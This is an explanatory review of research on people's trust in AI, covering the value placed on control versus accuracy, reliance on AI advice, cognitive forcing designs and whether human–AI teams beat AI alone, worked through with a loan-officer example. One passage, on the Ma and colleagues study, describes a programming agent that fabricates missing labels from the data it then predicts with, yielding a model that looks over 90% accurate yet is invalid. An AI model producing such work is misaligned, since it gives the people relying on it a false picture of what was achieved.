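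In the 2025 experiments, people compared an algorithm and an expert side by side. Each person saw one pair and marked a preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). For an imagined investment, each agent promised a profit of 3% or 21%, and either gave advice that the person could refuse or invested the money automatically. Another experiment repeated this with £1 of real money. In a dating experiment, the benefit was a match with 75% or 95% accuracy. Each experiment had about 210 participants. (The abstract gives a total of 841, which is 210 too many, so it may count an experiment that the paper leaves out.)

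The table gives the number of points by which each advantage moved people towards the agent that offered it:

| Experiment | Higher profit or accuracy, from the algorithm | Higher profit or accuracy, from the expert | Final say, with the algorithm | Final say, with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Real investment of £1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | Not significant | Not significant |
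| Imagined date | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If these effects simply add up, people would clearly choose a promised 21% from an algorithm that decides alone over a promised 3% from an expert who leaves them the final say. For a date, they would value the final say slightly more than the extra accuracy.

Schaap and colleagues suggest that dating is more subjective than investing and closer to a person's identity. The benefit was also easier to judge for investing, since a 21% profit is seven times a 3% profit, but it is hard to say what a 95% accurate date would be. That could explain why the benefit mattered less for dating, but not why control mattered more. A simpler reason control mattered more may be that few people want to spend an evening with someone they had no chance to turn down.

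Schaap and colleagues go too far in concluding from the real-money experiment that control is unimportant when the stakes are real. They chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, but control had only a small effect on imagined investments, so they could easily have missed a similar effect with real money. Participants also had only £1 at stake, so they had little to lose by giving up the final say.

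The 2023 and 2025 results for investments differ. When people judged one agent at a time, control explained 5% to 7% of the variation in how readily they accepted the investment decision, and the size of the profit explained 3% to 4%. When they compared two agents, each agent's profit explained at least 20% of the variation in preference, and control only 1% or 2%. The questions weren't identical, but the most likely reason is that a 20% profit is hard to judge until people see it next to a 3% profit, while they can judge the value of having the final say without a comparison. Loan officers normally work with one model, so they may care more about control than they would if they could see a better model beside it.

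### How to put a price on control

Schaap and colleagues' experiments are a simple kind of conjoint study, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. Researchers usually vary the features at random and estimate how much each one adds to an option's appeal. Suppose such a study with loan officers gave these invented weights:

Appeal of a model = 0.05 × accuracy in percentage points + 0.60 if officers have a veto

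The veto is then worth 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12 percentage points of accuracy. An 80% accurate model with a veto scores 4.0 + 0.6 = 4.6, the same as a 92% accurate model without one. The bank's 90% model scores 4.5, so officers would narrowly prefer the 80% model they can overrule.

The figure of 12 points holds only for the range of accuracy that the study tested. If the models were between 70% and 90% accurate, the study didn't measure how much officers value accuracy above 90%. They might value it less, with a weight of 0.02 per point. The veto would then be worth 30 points of accuracy, but a model that is already 90% accurate can improve by at most 10.

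People may also judge a model's accuracy relative to the best and worst models they are offered. Suppose going from the worst model to the best always adds 1.0 to a model's appeal, and a veto always adds 0.6. If the models range from 70% to 90% accuracy, each percentage point adds 0.05, so the veto is worth 12 points. If they range from 80% to 90%, each point adds 0.10, so the veto is worth only 6 points, even though the officers like vetoes just as much.

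Schaap and colleagues didn't calculate how much profit or accuracy the final say was worth to people, but their averages allow a rough estimate. For imagined investments, it was worth about 4 to 6 percentage points of profit. For dates, the estimate is 26 to 28 points of accuracy, but the experiment tested a difference of only 20 points, and an agent that is 75% accurate can't improve by more than 25. We can safely conclude only that, for dates, the final say mattered more than the difference between 75% and 95% accuracy.

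*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), a study of welfare decisions, measured the trade-off between accuracy and speed rather than between accuracy and control. It reports that Americans accepted a loss of 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week that AI saved them. The study tested savings of one to six weeks and losses of 5 to 30 points, so we can infer little from the rate about a system that saves half a year.

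### What job seekers want from a hiring system

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) ran a larger conjoint study with 1,919 US job seekers. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied workers on Mechanical Turk.) Each person made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems differed in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what else they offered applicants.

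| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the decision with AI's help, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can have a human review the decision | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
| An independent body checks the system for bias | 6.8 |

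Having a human decide mattered about as much to people as cutting the rate of wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points. If the study had tested only rates of 10% and 20%, the effect of fewer errors would have been about 14 points, and having a human decide would have looked twice as important. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the effects as exchange rates. The effects are averages over people who may want quite different things.

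The study also gives a new way to separate the wish to correct errors from the wish to have a say. When wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, the value applicants placed on a human review changed by less than 3 percentage points in either direction. If they wanted the review only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. Similarly, in the forecasting experiments, people liked an adjustable model about equally well whether they could change its forecasts a little or a lot.

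Another explanation is that applicants doubted a review would help at a company whose system makes so many mistakes. The study didn't tell them how often reviews succeeded, and it presented reviews as involving no delay or effort. Job seekers are also the people being judged, so their right to have someone else review a rejection differs from a loan officer's power to overrule a model.

### Paying to choose for oneself

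Some experiments directly measure how much money people give up to keep a choice. In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), 50 people repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes. In one block, they won £10 for the right shape and nothing for the wrong one. In another, they lost £10 for the wrong shape. There was no rule to learn, and people were right half the time. They could then hand each new choice to an algorithm, whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen.

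Letting the algorithm choose was the better option on half of the trials, but people did so on only 29%. When they could win money, they kept the choice on 47% of the trials where the algorithm was the better option, but handed it over on only 5% of the trials where their own guess was better.

On average, people were equally likely to hand over a choice or keep it when the algorithm was worth £8.15 to them and their own guess was worth £5. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call the £3.15 difference a control premium. People thought their guesses were right 57% of the time, when the true figure was 50%, and allowing for this lowers the premium to £2.50. A free algorithm would have had to be right about 80% of the time before people were as likely to use it as to guess for themselves.

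That makes the sacrifice look larger than it was. Participants were paid the average result of ten random trials, and their poor choices about when to hand over cost them about £0.70 per trial on average, so their expected loss for the whole session was also about £0.70. Some may have been willing to lose that much to have something to do.

The experiment is still good evidence that people can refuse a system without distrusting it. The screen showed the success rates, and the instructions truthfully described how the algorithms worked, so many of the people who refused the algorithm probably believed it would do better.

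In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) found a similar preference with a human partner. Participants could bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on their partner's answer to another question. By their own estimates of who would be right, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

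People differed widely around the average. In Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), a working-paper version of the study, the most common premium was zero. More than a quarter of participants would pay to depend on themselves, and some would pay to avoid it. If loan officers differ as much, a model they cannot veto could bother a minority a great deal and leave many others indifferent.

In both experiments, people gave up some of their own earnings to have control. A loan officer who overrules a good model mostly loses the bank's money, which might make control more tempting. But the officer has to answer for the losses, and may find it easier to blame the model if they had no say in the decision.

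### An adviser or a delegate?

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) kept the AI model the same but varied how much it did by itself. In groups of three, 243 people played three games in which they traded coloured chips. An "Advisor" suggested offers, a "Coach" commented on offers that people had drafted, and a "Delegate" traded for them. On each turn, people could use the AI or act alone.

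More participants chose the Advisor as their favourite (44%) than the Delegate (19%). Yet only access to the Delegate significantly increased groups' gains compared with having no AI. The model's offers created more value than people's offers in all three games, but with the Advisor and the Coach, people often changed or ignored its suggestions.

These people's choices are weaker evidence than the shape-choosers' that people will give up money for control, because some of the money they gave up would have gone to others. The Delegate's offers also benefited players who weren't using AI, raising their gains by 21.6%, so someone who preferred the Advisor may have lost little personally. The game also involved trading with other people, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that participants changed the offers to fit cautious social norms, which is a different motive from wanting control for its own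 sake.

All these results are about which system people chose. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) comes closer to varying both accuracy and control and measuring trust. Its 157 participants rated an adviser who helped a student choose courses. In some versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser missed it. The adviser either asked an AI system to check the plan, had the plan checked automatically or worked without AI. But the adviser had the control and the participants rated their trust, so the study can't show how having control affects a decision-maker's own trust.

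### Why errors did not put off daily chatbot users

The boldest claim for agency outside the laboratory comes from Beacock and colleagues, who studied 51 chatbot users. These users often kept using AI after serious errors because they felt it had made them more capable. They first recorded examples of their use, then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. They described getting better at completing tasks, thinking clearly, handling emotions, and dealing with other people and institutions. One parent of an autistic child, for instance, felt better able to judge the experts who offered support.

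Many of these gains in agency depended on good answers. One man wanted to repair a door but didn't know what a part was called, and he felt more capable because ChatGPT correctly identified it from a photo. So when perceived gains in agency outweigh errors, part of the reason may be that useful answers outweigh wrong ones, which is consistent with the view that trust depends on accuracy. A salesman described his own use in roughly those terms, saying that if an error was unlikely and would do little harm, "it's worth the risk".

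Some participants also reported no gain in agency. One, who worked in the semiconductor industry, used AI often, but only to look things up. He had always felt in charge of his life, and AI hadn't changed that. Feeling more capable may encourage people to use chatbots, but some people evidently use them without that feeling.

Beacock and colleagues suggest that perceived agency may now play the role that trust used to play in explaining why people use AI. But agency in their broad sense can grow while participation shrinks. Someone who lets a chatbot write a difficult email may feel more capable than ever after doing less of the work. As the medical student's remark showed, people can also keep using a chatbot without trusting it. (Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini, funded the research.)

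### Why the better predictor may not be the bigger cause

Researchers often compare accuracy and agency by running a regression on questionnaire answers, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome when the others are held constant. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a framework for designing workplaces, cites a study of factories in which workers' sense of control over AI-mediated decisions was the "single strongest predictor" of their wellbeing and continued use of AI tools. The paper treats this finding as direct evidence for the mechanism in its own theory. Although the study was not about trust, inferring a cause from a predictor would be just as doubtful in a study that was.

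How well something predicts trust depends on how much it varies among the people in the survey. Suppose each extra percentage point of perceived accuracy raises an officer's trust by 0.05, and each extra point of felt agency on a seven-point scale raises it by 0.2. Multiplying each effect by the typical spread among officers shows how strongly it predicts trust:

| Officers surveyed | Typical spread in perceived accuracy | Contribution of accuracy | Typical spread in felt agency | Contribution of agency |
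|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use the same model | 2 points | 0.1 | 1.5 points | 0.3 |
| Use models of very different quality | 12 points | 0.6 | 1.5 points | 0.3 |

Agency predicts trust better than accuracy does, by three to one, among officers who share a model, but accuracy is the better predictor, by two to one, among the others. A survey at a single bank, where everyone uses the same software, will therefore tend to favour agency, even though the causes of trust are the same in both groups.

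If a survey measures agency with ten careful statements and perceived accuracy with one vague one, agency will probably predict trust better for that reason alone. And if people answer all the questions in one sitting, as they did in *From Evidence to Decision*, a good or bad mood can push their ratings of control and trust in the same direction.

Mediation analysis looks more convincing because it often starts from a real experiment. The researcher gives half of the officers a slider that adjusts the model, finds that these officers report more agency and more trust, and then estimates how much of the rise in trust went through agency:

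Indirect effect = effect of the slider on agency × link between agency and trust among officers with the same kind of slider access

The researcher assigned the slider at random, so its measured effect on felt agency is causal. The link between felt agency and trust is still a correlation, because agency wasn't randomly assigned, and it can produce an indirect effect where none exists. Suppose the slider raises felt agency by 1 point and trust by 0.4 points, but raises trust only because it makes the model seem more accurate. Suppose too that enthusiasm for technology raises both agency and trust, so that each extra point of agency comes with 0.4 extra points of trust, whether or not the officer has a slider. The analysis then gives an indirect effect of 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is the whole rise in trust, even though agency caused none of it.

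Control can easily change perceived accuracy. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people who played a game with an AI partner mostly chose a partner whose behaviour they could control, and they judged such partners more predictable and more effective. Including perceived accuracy in the analysis would help, but only if the researcher measured it well and no unmeasured influence remained.

Assigning both accuracy and control at random would avoid these problems, but the result would still depend on the levels of accuracy and control compared. Even if moving from the 80% model to the 90% one raised trust more than a veto did, accuracy might have the smaller effect if the models were 88% and 90% accurate, or if the officers could change the model itself as well as its decisions.

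## Does more trust lead to better decisions?

A bank wants loan officers to trust its model mainly so that they make better decisions. If trust only makes officers follow more of the model's advice, it improves their decisions when the model is more accurate than they are and worsens them when the model is less accurate. Officers who can tell good advice from bad can do better than those who just follow more of it, but trust questionnaires don't measure this skill.

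### A worked example

Suppose an officer can only approve or refuse, and judges 100 applications before seeing the model's advice. The officer is right 70% of the time and the model 80%. Their errors are independent, so the model is right 80% of the time whether or not the officer is. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the applications, and the other combinations are calculated the same way. The last column shows the same officer with a model that is right only 60% of the time.

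| Officer's first answer | Model's advice | Applications, 80% model | Applications, 60% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 42 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 28 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 12 |

With two options, the officer and the model disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. With the 80% model, that happens on 14 + 24 = 38 applications. The officer gets the 56 applications where both are right and has no reason to reconsider the 6 where both are wrong, so the result depends on the other 38. An officer who switches to the model's answer in 30% of those, regardless of who is right, keeps 70% of the 14 that the officer had right and gains 30% of the 24 that the model had right.

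| Model | Switches when the model is right | Switches when the model is wrong | Calculation | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 30% | 56 + 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 24 | 73% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 56 + 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 24 | 76% |
| 80% | 60% | 30% | 56 + 0.7 × 14 + 0.6 × 24 | 80.2% |
| 60% | 30% | 30% | 42 + 0.7 × 28 + 0.3 × 18 | 67% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 42 + 0.4 × 28 + 0.6 × 18 | 64% |

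When the officer switches equally often whether the model is right or wrong, the calculation reduces to:

Final accuracy = officer's accuracy + switch rate × (model's accuracy − officer's accuracy)

So indiscriminate switching moves the officer's accuracy from 70% towards the model's, whether that is higher or lower, but never past it. In the speed-dating experiments, people who saw a model's record trusted the more accurate models more, which is the useful kind of trust.

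The officer in the third row does only slightly better than the model alone. This officer switches in 18.6 of the 38 disagreements (49%), less often than the officer who reached 76%. A higher switch rate therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, even with a good model. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of following the advice and treats the ability to tell cases apart separately.

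The formula for indiscriminate switching holds even if the errors aren't independent, but telling good advice from bad helps less when the officer and the model make the same mistakes. If both were wrong on 15 applications instead of 6, there would be only 20 disagreements, and the officer in the third row would end up at 77.5%. Combining judgments is valuable when the mistakes differ. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems together did better than people or AI alone, because their errors differed and cancelled out.

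### Do people with AI beat the AI alone?

More trust usually doesn't lead to better decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. (Michelle Vaccaro is not the Vaccaro who studied social media settings.) Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.

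| Comparison | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content such as text or images | 0.19 (could be zero) |

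The −0.54 means that where the AI was better, people would have scored higher on average by accepting all its recommendations. They relied on it too little or in the wrong cases, but the figure doesn't show which, because neither of this team's analyses measured trust.

The 0.46 is more surprising, because people gained from an AI that was worse than they were, which indiscriminate switching can't produce. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own opinion, and they illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In one, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. In another, the AI classified pictures of birds with 73% accuracy and people with 81%, and together they reached 90%. The officer in the worked example could also gain from the 60% model. Switching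 in 60% of the cases where the model is right and 10% of those where it is wrong would give 42 + 0.9 × 28 + 0.6 × 18 = 78%.

Most of the AI systems in that analysis are now old. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built AI agents that search for new experiments on generative AI, read them and update the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that tested the AI alone, so the second figure is much less certain than the size of the collection suggests. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, better AI has not obviously made people better at combining its judgement with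 their own.

Part of the problem may be that few experiments gave participants feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants whether their answers were correct. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they did clearly worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (effect size −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (0.3), although the true effect could be zero. None of these studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result. Ahn and colleagues did vary it at random and found only small gains in accuracy, which suggests that feedback alone may not help much.

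### Does trust go with accepting the right advice?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* by asking 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The researchers had trained a model that was right 98% of the time, then altered its inputs so that half of its advice was wrong. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car each AI answer was based on. Participants were never told whether their own answers were right.

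On average, people changed 0.6 wrong answers to right ones and 1.0 right answers to wrong ones, so the advice lowered their score by about 0.4 out of twelve. Switching at random would produce the same pattern if people had initially been right on about 62% of the cars, because they would have had more right answers than wrong ones to change.

In the researchers' statistical model, trust in the AI's competence predicted harmful changes (0.27, p = 0.019) but not helpful ones (0.08, p = 0.434). The simple correlations were closer, at 0.26 with harmful changes and 0.17 with helpful ones, and with 200 people a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. People who trusted the AI probably switched more often in both directions, and did worse because the advice was so poor. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, the same trust would probably have helped them.

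The title and abstract attribute the harm to explanations, but the experiment supports that claim less well. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it transparent trusted it more. But having an explanation correlated at only about 0.10 with trust and with harmful changes, and neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The researchers also randomly assigned only the explanations. People rated their trust after all twelve cars, so following the AI may have raised their ratings.

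People who held the AI more responsible for the outcome made more harmful changes (0.33, p < 0.001). Perhaps people who feel that a decision is their own check the advice more carefully. If so, a sense of agency could improve decisions without raising trust. But this result is also a correlation, and people may hold the AI responsible because they deferred to it.

AI agents make the problem harder because people have to judge a whole piece of work instead of one answer. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, with the help of a programming agent. A large company had used the same task in hiring. The instructions mentioned that the data didn't record who had left.

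Left to itself, the agent invents the missing information from the same data it then uses for prediction. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours as leaving, then use working hours to predict who leaves. The model looks more than 90% accurate but has learned nothing about who leaves. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it.

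People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such work were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI (0.53), but their work was not detectably better. This doesn't rule out a real benefit or harm, because the sample was too small to detect a correlation much below 0.5 and trust was also correlated with expertise. It does show how far confidence can differ from quality, since hardly anyone had good reason to be confident about a model with that flaw.

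What people delegated mattered more than what they said about trust. Participants who stayed more involved finished less of the task (−0.59) but better understood what they had made (0.73). One designer sent the agent two prompts and produced everything the task required, but afterwards could not explain how the model worked or identify a gap in the data.

Ma and colleagues also write in their abstract that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is thin. People who planned by exploring the data and breaking up the task scored 65% for validity, and those who pasted in the instructions scored 51%, but the researchers didn't test that difference. They did compare the validity scores of people who understood their work well (62%) and those who didn't (51%), and the difference was not significant. There is much better evidence that delegators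 finished more and understood less.

### Designs that make people think first

If people accept bad advice because they don't think about it, software could make them think, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals with a similar-tasting one. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others got the suggestion and an explanation straight away, or no AI at all. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

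| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people succeeded more than three times as often if they were forced to think, though they would still have done better on those meals without the AI. Their overall score hardly changed, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient in about 67% of the other meals when forced to think and 72% when not. The designs seem to have made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

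Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked these designs slightly less and trusted the AI slightly less when using them (3.72 versus 3.91 out of 5), but neither difference was significant, so the popular summary that people dislike what helps them is a little too strong. Participants who trusted the AI more followed its wrong ingredient choices more often, but did not detectably follow its right ones more often, much as in the car experiment. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the forcing designs than people who don't.

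Later tests have given mixed results:

- The Bremen study found the reverse for deciding first, which increased the acceptance of wrong advice.
- *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. They did least for people who don't enjoy mental effort.
- In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that argued against the decision-maker instead of recommending an answer reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. An AI that only supplied analysis reduced both, but only when its performance was poor.

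In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to writing with AI. Their 214 participants reviewed the AI's plan for a text before judging the draft. Asking them to look for hidden assumptions in the plan reduced overreliance most, with no extra mental effort. Participants thought it was more helpful to imagine how the result would change if one step of the plan were different. Doing both exercises was no better than looking for assumptions alone, and may have been worse.

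Whether a bank should use cognitive forcing depends on how accurate its model is. In the worked example, a design that lowered the officer's switch rate from 60% to 30%, whether the model was right or wrong, would raise accuracy from 64% to 67% with the 60%-accurate model but lower it from 76% to 73% with the 80%-accurate one. With a good model, cognitive forcing is worth using only if it makes officers more selective about when they switch.

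### When people change the recommendation

Being able to adjust a model's forecasts makes people more willing to use it. Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024) measured how this ability affects accuracy. Their 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, forecast the maths percentiles of American high-school students, the task that Dietvorst and colleagues had used. They could take each set of forecasts from an algorithm or another person, and they knew both were equally accurate. Some had to submit the forecasts unchanged, and others could adjust them freely.

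People who couldn't change the algorithm's recommendations chose to use it 66% of the time, and letting people change them raised this by 7 percentage points. It also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = 0.04), while people's confidence in the forecasts they submitted rose from 41 to 48 out of 100. People who could change the recommendations changed 63% of them. They were slightly less likely to change those that were off by at least 26 percentiles than the rest (60% against 64%), and made smaller changes when they did.

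Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail as an emergency brake on the algorithm's worst forecasts. That is a little harsh, because participants saw the same facts about each student as the algorithm did. The worst forecasts were for students who did surprisingly well or badly given those facts, so nobody could have spotted those forecasts from the facts alone.

The loss of 0.6 percentiles may also be worth accepting if the alternative is that people don't use the algorithm at all. Suppose 47% of people use a fixed model and 71% an adjustable one, as in the online experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. Suppose too that people's own forecasts are off by 22 percentiles, an invented figure, and that the Swiss errors apply to the model:

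Fixed model: 0.47 × 17.4 + 0.53 × 22 = 19.8

Adjustable model: 0.71 × 18.0 + 0.29 × 22 = 19.2

The adjustable model gives the better average, although people's adjustments make its forecasts worse. With these shares, its average would still be better as long as people's own forecasts were off by more than about 19 percentiles. A bank that can require officers to use the model does not have this reason to let them adjust it.

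Professionals often have information that the system lacks, so their changes are more likely to help, but that isn't enough by itself. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the predictions and their own readings as independent, even though the two overlapped. More trust would probably have helped these doctors, as it might have helped the vending-machine workers in Tokyo.

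Staff in Catalan prisons may rely too much on RisCanvi, a system that predicts which inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding that staff agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. Agreement that high leaves little room for human judgement to improve decisions. It doesn't prove overreliance, however, because staff may be agreeing mostly with low-risk ratings, and the figure doesn't show whether the few changes they made were good ones.

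The clearest case of useful overrides comes from a child-welfare hotline in the United States, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the county's software display some incorrect risk scores. The call workers were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information, including what the caller had told them. A loan officer who knows why an applicant changed jobs is in a similar position. The Swiss students, by contrast, had only the facts the algorithm had already used.
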